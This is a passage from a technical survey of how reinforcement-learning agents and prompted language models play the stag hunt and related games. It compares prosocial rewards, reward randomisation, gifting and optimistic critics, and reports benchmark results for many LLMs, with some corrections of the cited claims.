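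Prosocial rewards can also slow learning. If an agent's actions hardly affect its partner, the partner's payoff adds mostly noise. Suppose that payoff varies as much as the agent's own but does not depend on the agent's actions. With α = 0.5, an action's effect on the reward halves, but the noise falls only to about 71 per cent of its former level, so the agent needs about twice as many samples to tell which action is better.

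### Shared rewards in later work

Later researchers extended the reward formula to larger groups and asked how much sharing a game requires. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and receives an equal part of what the others give up:

reward = s × own reward + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) × sum of the others' rewards

For two agents, s is 1 − α. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced this measure for simpler games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 0.6, because once each agent gives up 40 per cent of its reward, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does.

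This method relies on cooperation always raising the group's total, which hunting doesn't do. In the running example, two foragers earn a total of 2, and if one of them starts hunting, the total drops to −2. Equal sharing can therefore make cooperation the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma regardless of what the partner does, but in the stag hunt it only lowers the threshold to 0.4, so each agent still needs some confidence that the other will hunt.

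*SocialJax* (2025) presents a set of test environments for groups of reinforcement learners and reports that good outcomes required some exchange of rewards in every environment. In two versions of a game about restraint in harvesting, agents did well at an exchange ratio of 0.75, but a third version, in which restraint was harder, needed a fully common reward. However, a common reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned anything, and it lets an agent benefit from others' work while doing nothing.

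Agents may not need a prosocial reward to coordinate on stag if one of them can influence what the other learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 90 per cent of baseline runs of a repeated stag hunt ended with both agents choosing hare, for an average reward of 1.30 per step. When one agent was a *shaper*, trained to account for its effect on the other's learning, runs consistently ended with both choosing stag and earning about 3.96. Like a prosocial agent, a shaper needs a partner that keeps learning.

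The largest recent test of a shared reward involves language models working as a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every role in an organisation of up to nine agents. They gave the whole group a single reward and didn't try to work out what each agent had contributed. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. They used large batches of training data because spreading one reward over many agents and long tasks makes the policy gradient noisier. Peysakhovich and Lerer had anticipated this problem, but it didn't prevent learning at this scale.

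But the model became less willing to hunt as it was trained on the shared reward. Zarov and colleagues gave successive versions of it a stag hunt with eight players, in which stag paid off only if at least six chose it and hare paid a guaranteed 4 tokens. The share of stag choices fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents chose hare because they doubted that enough others would join, and their written reasoning did not become more self-interested.

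Such doubts can make a hunt fail, which then reinforces them. In one late run, four of the eight players chose stag in the first round and the hunt failed. If each of a player's seven partners then hunts half the time, the chance that at least five of them do is only 23 per cent. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents received the prosocial reward in the stag hunt itself, while this model received a shared reward for other work, so the results don't contradict each other. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so their result doesn't establish that the shared reward caused the decline.

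## Random rewards, gifts and optimistic critics in deep reinforcement learning

Prosocial rewards helped least in the grid game where two agents had to catch a stag together, and they require a designer who can make agents value each other's payoffs. Researchers have since tried other ways to get deep reinforcement learners to hunt the stag. They have trained agents in altered versions of the game, let agents give each other reward, and had each agent learn as if its partner will always cooperate.

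### How rarely policy gradient finds the stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, first worked out how often ordinary policy gradient leads to joint hunting. Two agents each start with a hunting probability drawn evenly from 0 to 1, then follow the gradient of their own expected payoff. Write λ for the ratio (h − c) / (m − g), so that the hunting threshold is p* = 1/(1 + λ). The theorem states that when λ is below 1, the chance of ending at joint hunting is at most

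1 − (1/(1 + λ))² = (2λ + λ²) / (1 + λ)²

If both agents start below the threshold, both become less likely to hunt and the pair ends up foraging. This happens with probability p*², so the pair ends up hunting at most 1 − p*² of the time. In the running example, where λ is 0.25, the bound is 36 per cent.

The true chance is much lower, because most pairs with only one agent above the threshold also end up foraging. Under the update rule in the proof, each agent's hunting probability changes in proportion to how far its partner's is above or below the threshold p*. The average of the two probabilities therefore moves away from p*, and the pair hunts only if that average starts above it. For a threshold of at least one half, this has probability 2(1 − p*)², or 8 per cent in the running example.

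Tang and colleagues tested games with h = 4, c = 3 and m = 1 and four penalties for hunting alone:

| g | Threshold p* | Upper bound in the theorem | Chance under the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

They trained agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Across ten random seeds per game, agents rarely reached joint hunting, and did so less often as the penalty grew. Ten seeds are too few to estimate such low rates, so the runs support the direction of the effect in the theorem but can't confirm its numerical values.

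Restarting training until a pair of agents hunts is a poor remedy. Tang and colleagues show that the number of restarts needed grows at least in proportion to 1/λ. Under the exact gradient it grows with 1/λ², so about 5,000 restarts are needed at g = −100.

### Training in games with random rewards

Their alternative is to vary the rewards instead of the starting policies. The procedure, *reward-randomised policy gradient*, has four steps:

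1. Draw several random reward functions for the same game.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each.
3. Score every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. Continue training that pair in the original game.

This works in the stag hunt because joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the original game. Agents that learn to hunt together under different payoffs have no reason to stop when the original payoffs return.

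A second theorem states that if all four payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, training on N random games produces a hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. The success rate per game doesn't depend on how dangerous hunting alone is in the original game. The figure of 0.6 is slightly too favourable. In a quarter of random games, hunting is better whatever the partner does, and all pairs learn to hunt. Another quarter are coordination games, in which half the pairs learn to hunt, by symmetry. The success rate per game is therefore 37.5 per cent rather than 40. The proof also counts some games in which each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, where pairs can't settle on joint hunting. The correction makes little practical difference, since ten random games still produce a hunting pair about 99 per cent of the time.

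In a stag hunt of ten rounds with g = −50, agents trained on the original payoffs always foraged and earned a combined 20 points. Other agents trained with a reward of 4 for joint hunting and nothing for any other outcome, which made the hunting threshold zero. They earned 74.8 of a possible 80 points when they returned to the original game without further training. Other random rewards led to much worse results, and one pair learned to mismatch in every round and scored −470. The method therefore depends on the third step, in which someone has to know which outcome counts as good.

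For games on a grid, Tang and colleagues keep the list of rewarded events and randomise only the points for each. Monster-Hunt resembles Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag game. An apple gives 2 points, catching the monster together gives each agent 5, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Some random rewards led pairs to wait together in a corner for the monster. With further training in the original game, the agents learned a better strategy, which is to meet first and then chase the monster side by side. The full method earned clearly more than six baselines, including a shared reward and several techniques for encouraging exploration. In Escalation, where agents step together along a lit path, removing the penalty for being abandoned was enough to produce the best strategy.

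### Where a shared reward falls short

The most informative comparison with shared rewards comes from Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can hunt scripted cells more efficiently if they stay close, but the larger agent can then eat the smaller. Agents lose points for losing mass in the standard version but not in the aggressive version. Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the other agent and how much the agents shared rewards. All scores below are calculated using the original rewards and averaged over three seeds.

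| Training | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.08 | 3.55 |
| Best of several runs with original rewards | 3.82 | 3.35 |
| Fully shared reward | 3.84 | 4.62 |
| Best random reward, before further training | 3.84 | 5.97 |
| Best random reward, after further training | 4.34 | 8.91 |

In the standard version, the shared reward was the best of the random rewards, and further training added only a little. Running ordinary training several times and keeping the best result did about as well as sharing.

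In the aggressive version, the shared reward produced almost no joint hunting. When one agent ate the other, both received credit, so the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner to be eaten. The best starting point was training with individual rewards and no bonus for eating the partner. After further training with the bonus restored, the agents hunted together and took turns feeding part of their mass to each other. Being eaten carries no penalty in this version, so part of the jump to 8.91 comes from the scoring rules rather than better hunting.

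Tang and colleagues also used the varied pairs as training partners for a single adaptive agent. In the ten-round stag hunt, this agent hunted in 9.3 rounds with a partner that always hunted. With a partner that always foraged, it still hunted in 3.6 rounds on average, and results varied widely between runs. Each lone hunt loses 50 points, so the agent lost many points while working out what kind of partner it had.

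### Letting agents give reward away

Randomising rewards requires control over what both agents are trained to maximise. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) leave each agent selfish but let it give its partner a fixed amount, usually 10 points, in addition to hunting or foraging. The giver loses the same amount.

An agent always loses 10 points when it gives a gift, so in a single round it does better by not giving, whatever its partner does. Wang and colleagues prove that the game's pure equilibria therefore stay the same and that no agent gives gifts in them. Any effect has to come from gifts that agents make early in training and later stop making.

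Their stag hunt has the running example's payoffs, except that hunting alone earns −2, −6 or −10. The hunting thresholds are 0.75, 0.875 and 0.917, respectively. In each game, they trained *deep Q-networks* (Q-learners whose estimates come from a neural network) 1,024 times. The table shows how many runs ended with everyone hunting.

| Game | Threshold p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
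| g = −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| g = −6 | 0.875 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| g = −10 | 0.917 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| g = −6, three agents | 0.875 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| g = −6, four agents | 0.875 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| g = −6, ten rounds | 0.875 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty, and higher risk required larger gifts. At the lowest risk, gifts seem to have done slight harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, but the 3.4-point gap could also be chance. Even with gifts, roughly four pairs in five ended up foraging. A prosocial reward with α = 0.5 would bring all three thresholds below one half, but someone would have to impose it.

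In a single round, a gift doesn't change the receiver's threshold for hunting, because the gift arrives whether the receiver hunts or forages. Why gifts work is therefore less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe a gift as lowering the receiver's risk.

In their mathematical model, where agents follow exact policy gradients, the effect seems to come from learning to stop giving. For example, at g = −6, each agent might hunt without a gift 40 per cent of the time, forage without a gift 20 per cent, and use each of the two actions with a gift 20 per cent. Leaving out gifts received, hunting then earns −1.2 on average and foraging 1, but the cost of gifts lowers the agent's overall average to −4.3, so both actions without a gift do better than average. The gradient raises each action according to its advantage over the average, multiplied by how often the agent uses it,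 which is 0.4 × 3.1 = 1.25 for hunting and 0.2 × 5.3 = 1.06 for foraging. The gradient therefore favours hunting over foraging, even though the partner hunts only 60 per cent of the time, below the threshold of 0.875.

Giving up gifts therefore strengthens whichever action an agent already prefers. In a game where the payoffs favour foraging from most starting points, this helps hunting more often than it hurts. Deep Q-networks learn differently, so their results may have another cause.

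### A critic that assumes the best of the partner

In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht change how each agent evaluates its actions during training, but keep the rewards and actions the same. A Pareto Actor-Critic agent assumes that its partner will choose whatever gives the agent itself the highest return, while an ordinary agent averages over what its partner actually does.

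In their stag hunt, joint hunting pays 4, joint foraging 2, foraging beside a hunter 3 and hunting alone 0. With a partner that picks at random, hunting earns 2 on average and foraging 2.5, so an ordinary policy gradient moves towards foraging. With the most helpful partner, hunting earns 4 and foraging 3, so the gradient moves towards hunting. In general, an agent with the most helpful partner compares h, the payoff for joint hunting, with c, the payoff for foraging beside a hunter, so the penalty for hunting alone has no effect.

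This optimism is justified in a *no-conflict game*, where the joint policies that are best for one agent are best for all, because a partner that reasons the same way will take the helpful action. It can fail in other games. In Battle of the Sexes, each agent would expect the other to give way, and they would mismatch. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would expect its partner to cooperate and would therefore defect. Marden and colleagues' mood rule does not need the no-conflict assumption, but it learns far more slowly.

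To apply the idea, a critic learns the value of every combination of actions from the agents' real experience. For each action an agent can take, the critic finds the highest value over the partners' actions, and the agent's actor trains on that value. The critic needs all the agents' actions and observations during training, but afterwards each actor uses only its own observations.

Taking a maximum over uncertain estimates tends to select those that are too high, so Christianos and colleagues train the critic on the rewards of several real steps before they apply the maximum. With a single step, the critic's estimates became inflated and the agents earned much less.

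The experiments compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other algorithms over five seeds. MAPPO and MAA2C are policy-gradient methods with a critic that uses information from the whole game. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX combine individual agents' values into a value for the team. Friend Q-learning is based on the same assumption about partners as Pareto Actor-Critic but has no separate actor.

One test was the Climbing game, in which two agents with three actions each share a reward. The best joint choice gives 11, but if one agent deviates from it, the reward can be −30. With a partner that acts at random, the first agent's three actions give average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. With the most helpful partner, they give 11, 7 and 6. Averaging therefore favours the third action, even though its best possible reward is the lowest of the three.

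Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method to reach the best outcome in the Climbing game, its three-agent version, and the Penalty game. The Penalty game has two equally good outcomes worth 10, and agents that aim for different ones lose 100. Friend Q-learning agents often did so. Christianos and colleagues credit the separate policy network with avoiding this mismatch, though the maximum can't break the tie because it gives both good outcomes the same value.

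The pattern also held in tasks played on a grid. In a task where two agents push a boulder together, Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting joint pushes, and then it overtook every baseline. In a foraging task that gives a reward of 1 for lifting food together and a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt, all seven baselines had returns near zero with two agents. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO reached about 0.6.

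A test on all 21 types of two-action no-conflict game includes few hard cases. Fifteen types have only one equilibrium, and ordinary learners consistently solved all but three of the 21. Those three resemble a stag hunt, but none has a threshold above one half, so they are milder than any of the stag hunts in the gifting experiments.

The main limitation is scale, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A variant that sums values over pairs of agents can handle more agents, but it settled on a worse outcome in the three-agent Climbing game, where all three had to act together. Optimism also doesn't help agents that never stumble on a joint success. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents failed to learn to catch a fleeing stag for the same reason.

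### Earlier optimists

Claus and Boutilier introduced the Climbing and Penalty games in 1998, and optimistic learning methods soon followed. In Lauer and Riedmiller's *distributed Q-learning* (2000), an agent raises its estimate after a good result and ignores bad ones. *Lenient* learners, from 2006, ignore low rewards early in training, then gradually ignore fewer of them. *Hysteretic* Q-learning, from 2007, uses a smaller learning rate for bad results than for good ones. If that rate is ten times smaller, an agent in the running example comes to value hunting above foraging once its partner hunts more than 4/(10 + 4), or 29 per cent, of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary learner. Littman's Friend Q-learning (2001), like Pareto Actor-Critic, has to observe the other agents' actions, while the other older methods need only the agent's own actions and rewards.

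### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer must control | What training must have access to | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Both agents' rewards during training | The rewarded events and a way to score outcomes | No sampled reward leads to the better outcome |
| Gifts | The list of actions, and a way to transfer reward | Each agent's own reward | Low risk, or gifts too small for the risk |
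| Pareto Actor-Critic | How every agent learns | All agents' actions and observations | Conflicting interests, or many agents |

An agent trained with Pareto Actor-Critic also has little protection against a partner trained in another way. Its training objective does not account for failed coordination, so in the running example it could keep hunting while its partner always forages, losing 3 points every round.

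### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods relax one of these requirements. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the maximum with the entropic measure for risk-seeking players. A parameter moves the evaluation smoothly from the average to the best case, which is the extreme that Pareto Actor-Critic assumes. They report more reliable coordination than earlier optimistic methods that lacked this theoretical basis, but they assume that all agents receive identical rewards. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimistic estimates, which can only rise, to decide which actions agents should try more often.

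*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) removes the main restriction on the 2022 method, which was limited to no-conflict games. It reached the intended high-welfare outcome in a prisoner's dilemma and the game of Chicken as well as a stag hunt. Its baselines were MADDPG, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX, so the results don't show whether it beats Pareto Actor-Critic in games where both apply. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Communication and Computation Co-Optimization in Non-Cooperative Federated Learning Services* (2025) applies the older algorithm to competing service providers. What suits one provider may not suit the others, so the original argument for optimism no longer guarantees a good outcome.

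*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in Tang and colleagues' first theorem without randomising rewards. Its agents account for how their own behaviour changes what a partner learns next. If the agents' incentives line up in a certain way, this makes them more likely than ordinary policy-gradient agents to enter the basin of the better equilibrium. Experiments in the stag hunt were consistent with this.

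Success in a stag hunt is hard to interpret without knowing the game's threshold. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that three algorithms, one of them a plain policy-gradient method, reached joint hunting in all 30 runs of a game it describes as high-risk. But the game's payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 give a threshold of one half. The Climbing game remains a harder test, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses it because many algorithms get stuck at its safer outcomes.

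Agents that learn to hunt may also stop. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that optimistic learners are good at finding cooperation but lose it when a partner behaves erratically, much as Gonzales and colleagues' stag pairs lost return when a partner left its policy. Their remedy multiplies each policy update by

1 / (1 + β × p̂ × (1 − p̂))

where p̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts and β sets the degree of caution. With β = 4, updates shrink by half when the partner seems to be tossing a coin and stay almost full-sized when it is predictable. The agent needs to see only its partner's actions. Ganguly and colleagues report nearly 100 per cent cooperation under heavy partner noise that made prosocial and ordinary learners collapse, though the method failed when partners changed extremely fast.

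They also claim to prove that it lowers the hunting threshold. This seems inconsistent with the formula, because a positive multiplier changes the size of an update but not its direction. The multiplier can keep a hunting pair from overreacting to a few bad rounds, but a pair that starts with both agents below the threshold would still learn to forage, though more slowly.

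## Language models told the game in a prompt: payoffs and framing

The learners in the earlier cases came to hunt or forage because of the rewards they received while playing. A language model can play a stag hunt without having been rewarded in one before. An experimenter describes the game in a prompt, and the model replies with a choice. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, don't change while it plays. Its choice therefore depends on the text on which it first learned to predict the next word, the *fine-tuning* that later trained it to give answers people prefer, and the wording of the prompt.

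A language model gives each possible next word a score and usually picks one with the same formula that a Q-learner uses for Boltzmann exploration. In a Q-learner, a worse payoff for hunting alone soon lowers the score for hunting. By contrast, payoffs affect a language model's scores only if training has taught the model to use them, and a word such as "friend" or "rival" may affect the scores just as much. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the payoffs more likely to affect the answer, but the reasoning can also draw on textbook lessons that the model recalls only partly.

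If the game has several rounds, the prompt usually includes a record of the earlier ones, so a model can respond to its partner even though its parameters don't change. Its first choice, made before it has seen its partner act, depends only on the prompt. Groups that play and talk over many rounds are a separate case.

### Twenty-five models and two stag hunts

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts gave the payoffs in sentences, stated the number of rounds and listed what had happened so far. Each trial labeled the two actions with a random pair of neutral letters, such as J and F, and their order was shuffled every round. This prevented the word "stag" or a fixed position in the list from biasing models toward hunting.

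Two of the games were stag hunts, and foraging is risk-dominant in both:

| Game | h | c | m | g | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Risky | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played one another, themselves and simple fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. The other nine were larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and played only fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. Most games lasted ten rounds.

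Affonso reports a *coordination rate*, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, averaged over six games, but doesn't report how often each model chose stag. The six games are the stag hunts, two versions of Battle of the Sexes, a focal-point game in which players must settle on whichever option stands out, and matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching. The rates range from 62 to 85 per cent, and Affonso concludes that models have converged on similar coordination behaviour.

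This conclusion is too strong for the stag hunt, because a pair of models that always hunts scores 100 per cent, and so does a pair that always forages. The scale is also narrower than it looks. If the six games count equally, random play scores 50 per cent, and perfect matching in five games with random play in matching pennies scores about 92. The models' scores span more than half of that range. For the nine larger models, the rate also depends on how well they follow a partner's fixed pattern. A model that copied its partner's last choice would match an unchanging partner in at least nine rounds out of ten, but an alternating partner in at most one.

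Another of Affonso's comparisons suggests that the models may differ in how often they choose stag over hare, even when their coordination rates are similar. The models' choices varied more in a group of games that includes the stag hunts, the prisoner's dilemmas and the trust games than in competitive games such as auctions.

These results also don't show whether hunting falls as the threshold rises, because the two thresholds are too close together for a good test. If models responded to the threshold as strongly as Dal Bó and colleagues' students did in their first round, raising it from 0.67 to 0.75 would lower hunting by only five or six percentage points. Detecting this difference would take roughly 1,300 first choices per game, but Affonso's data average between 40 and 120 trials per game for each small model and between 8 and 14 for each large one.

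### Providers and generations

The models differed far more in ten games where cooperation conflicts with self-interest, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. None of the ten is a stag hunt. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

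Those comparisons are reasonably fair because the small models all met the same kinds of partner. The gap between Anthropic's small and large models is harder to interpret because the large model, Opus 4.6, had more cooperative partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 per cent of the time, about 32 points less than Opus. After the first round, Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku's 50 per cent. Based on the models' reported responses to cooperation and defection, the gap would have been only about 12 points if each had faced cooperation half the time. The models may have caused some of the difference in their partners' behaviour, since several fixed strategies respond to cooperation by cooperating.

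Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Neither result predicts what these models would do in a stag hunt, where players have no such incentive to defect in the last round, because a player whose partner hunts still does best by hunting.

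### Early tests with named contexts

An older experiment varied the social setting as well as the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all of which developers have long since replaced. They arranged the same four payoffs into four games, with the actions labelled C and D:

| Game | Both C | C alone | D beside C | Both D |
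|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. In Prisoner's Delight, C is better whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, hunting is payoff-dominant, and it is also risk-dominant because the threshold is only 1/6.

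Each game was set in one of five contexts: a meeting of two chief executives ("biz"), a diplomatic summit, a conference on environmental policy, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion ("team"), and a chat between friends. Lorè and Heydari ran each combination of game and context 300 times per model and asked the model to reply with a single letter.

In the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 stayed close to the mixed equilibrium, in which a player hunts the stag one time in six. Lorè and Heydari treat this as a rough benchmark for rational play, but it is a poor one because hunting the stag is the better choice whenever the partner does so more than one time in six. Across the four games, GPT-3.5 cooperated more when the players were described as friends or diplomats than when the game was set in business or environmental talks, and the setting influenced it more than the payoffs did.

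In the stag hunt, GPT-4 mostly cooperated (C) by hunting the stag, and it always did so in the setting between friends. In the business and diplomatic settings, it chose C less often than it did in Prisoner's Delight, where C carries no risk. LLaMa-2 cooperated less than GPT-4 in the stag hunt and mixed its choices more. It cooperated most between friends, followed by the environmental talks, and significantly less often in the business setting than in the diplomatic or team settings.

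Across all four games, GPT-4 tended to choose C when joint cooperation had the highest payoff, and D when exploiting a cooperator did. A player following this rule would hunt in every stag hunt, including the running example and a version in which a lone hunter loses 100. Because Lorè and Heydari used only one stag hunt, and an easy one, we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4 was following this rule or sensibly comparing the risks.

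They argue that context should not affect a rational player as long as the incentives stay the same. That holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection pays more whatever the partner does, but not in the stag hunt. The stag hunt's payoffs determine how confident a player must be that the partner will hunt before hunting too, and the setting may contain evidence about what the partner will do. Hunting with a friend and foraging with a rival can therefore both be correct under identical payoffs. The friendship prompt also changed the model's goal to choosing what would be best for the friendship. In effect, this raised the weight on the partner's payoff, much as Peysakhovich and Lerer did with their prosocial rewards.

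### Stories without payoffs

Two years later, Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used thousands of prisoner's dilemma stories instead of a handful of settings. A Llama model wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic (ten options), relationship between the players (three options) and world (real or imaginary). The stories described the outcomes in words, without numerical payoffs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose an action for one of the characters.

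GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 per cent of stories, with neutral acquaintances in 61 per cent and with enemies in 44 per cent. Llama's figures were 54, 49 and 40 per cent. Topic mattered more, with Llama cooperating in 75 per cent of stories about twenty-first-century global politics but in 26 per cent of those about sport. Whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference on average, but it had large effects in particular cases. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 98 per cent of real-world stories about fifth-century politics and in 37 per cent of imaginary-world ones.

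Robinson and Burden showed the models every story twice, swapping the labels of the two options the second time. The swap alone changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Llama and Claude and in 21 per cent for GPT-4o, usually towards less cooperation when the cooperative option came second. A study that presents the options in only one order could mistake this effect for a strategic preference.

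This method would be harder to extend to the stag hunt, because the ranking of the outcomes does not determine the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, the ranking is enough to make defection the better choice for a selfish player. But stag hunts with the same ranking can have very different thresholds. For example, payoffs of h = 10, c = 5, m = 4 and g = 0 give a threshold of 0.44, while 10, 9, 8 and 0 give 0.89. A reader who learns only that hunting alone is "by far the worst case" can't tell which of these two games is being described.

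### Stag hunts in high-stakes stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,535 scenarios based on a public database of AI risks, including 317 stag hunts and 490 prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and then graded them for realism and for fit with the intended game. Only 65 per cent of the stag hunt drafts passed, compared with 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, so stag hunts seem to be harder to write.

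Each scenario has two versions, one from each player's point of view. A model answered both separately, so it in effect played a single round against a copy of itself, without communication. The basic prompts gave no numbers. The table shows how often the pair reached the best joint outcome. In the stag hunt, both must choose stag to reach it. In Battle of the Sexes and the plain coordination game, the two choices only have to match.

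| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Battle of the Sexes | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% | 57% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% | 40% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 44% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% | 45% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% | 54% | 84% |
| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% | 40% | 81% |
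| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 9% | 57% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% | 50% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% | 50% | 88% |
| Average of all 15 models | 57% | 47% | 47% | 80% |

Newer or larger models did not hunt more. Among OpenAI's models, joint hunting fell from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 55 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 31 per cent for GPT-5.2. Smaller Gemini and Qwen models hunted far more than larger ones in the same family, while size made little difference within the Claude and Llama families. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the test five times on part of the benchmark, most models' stag hunt rates varied by only a few points, so chance does not explain gaps this large.

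These are rates of *joint* hunting, and a failure can be either a mismatch or joint foraging. If a pair hunts together in 20 per cent of scenarios, as Grok 4.1 Fast did, its average rate of choosing stag is between 20 and 60 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash the range is 85 to 93 per cent. With the running example's threshold of 0.8, a player should therefore hunt with Gemini 3 Flash and forage with Grok, if the models behaved in that game as they did in these stories. Playing against a copy also inflates the models' results slightly. Over all the games, scores were six points lower when different models played each other.

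In Battle of the Sexes, the models coordinated 47 per cent of the time on average, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano coordinated only 23 per cent of the time, as one would expect if each mostly chose its own favourite option. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 68 per cent. Almost every model did much better in the plain coordination game, where neither player has a favourite.

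The prisoner's dilemma results fit the final-round behaviour that Affonso observed. Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in Affonso's final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate, cooperated with its copy in only 9 per cent of the single-round stories. Claude Opus 4.5, which still cooperated 56 per cent of the time in that final round, cooperated in 98 per cent of the stories. The stories have high stakes and show no numbers, which may explain some of the increase.

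### Adding payoffs, shuffling options and removing the story

Cobben and colleagues also report how adding numerical payoffs to the stories changed play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points on average across 14 models, and the best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common. Most of the GPT-5 family became much less cooperative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative.

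Removing the story had a larger effect. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, models cooperated in almost half of the cases when given the full stories, but reached mutual defection 91 per cent of the time on average when given only the payoffs.

The stag hunt has two equilibria, joint hunting and joint foraging, so we can't predict a model's choice there from these figures by assuming that explicit numbers make models "more rational". A shift towards equilibrium play could be a shift towards either one. Numbers might favour hunting by making it clear that joint hunting has the highest payoff, or favour foraging by making the loss from hunting alone more prominent. The effect could even reverse between stag hunts with low and high thresholds.

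In the plain coordination game, the order of the options affected how often models matched. With explicit payoffs and the same order for both players, pairs matched 85 per cent of the time. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, though by only three to six for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often picked the first option on the list. Cobben and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it is also a good way to coordinate as long as both players see the same list. In a stag hunt, the same tendency would make a model look bold or cautious depending on which action came first.

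Six models read versions of all 1,535 scenarios that added an institution, letting the players exchange messages, sign contracts, make payments or follow a mediator's private recommendation. Across all six types of game combined, the mediator helped most, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent. In Chicken, messages and contracts made outcomes worse, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

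### Telling a model to be cautious

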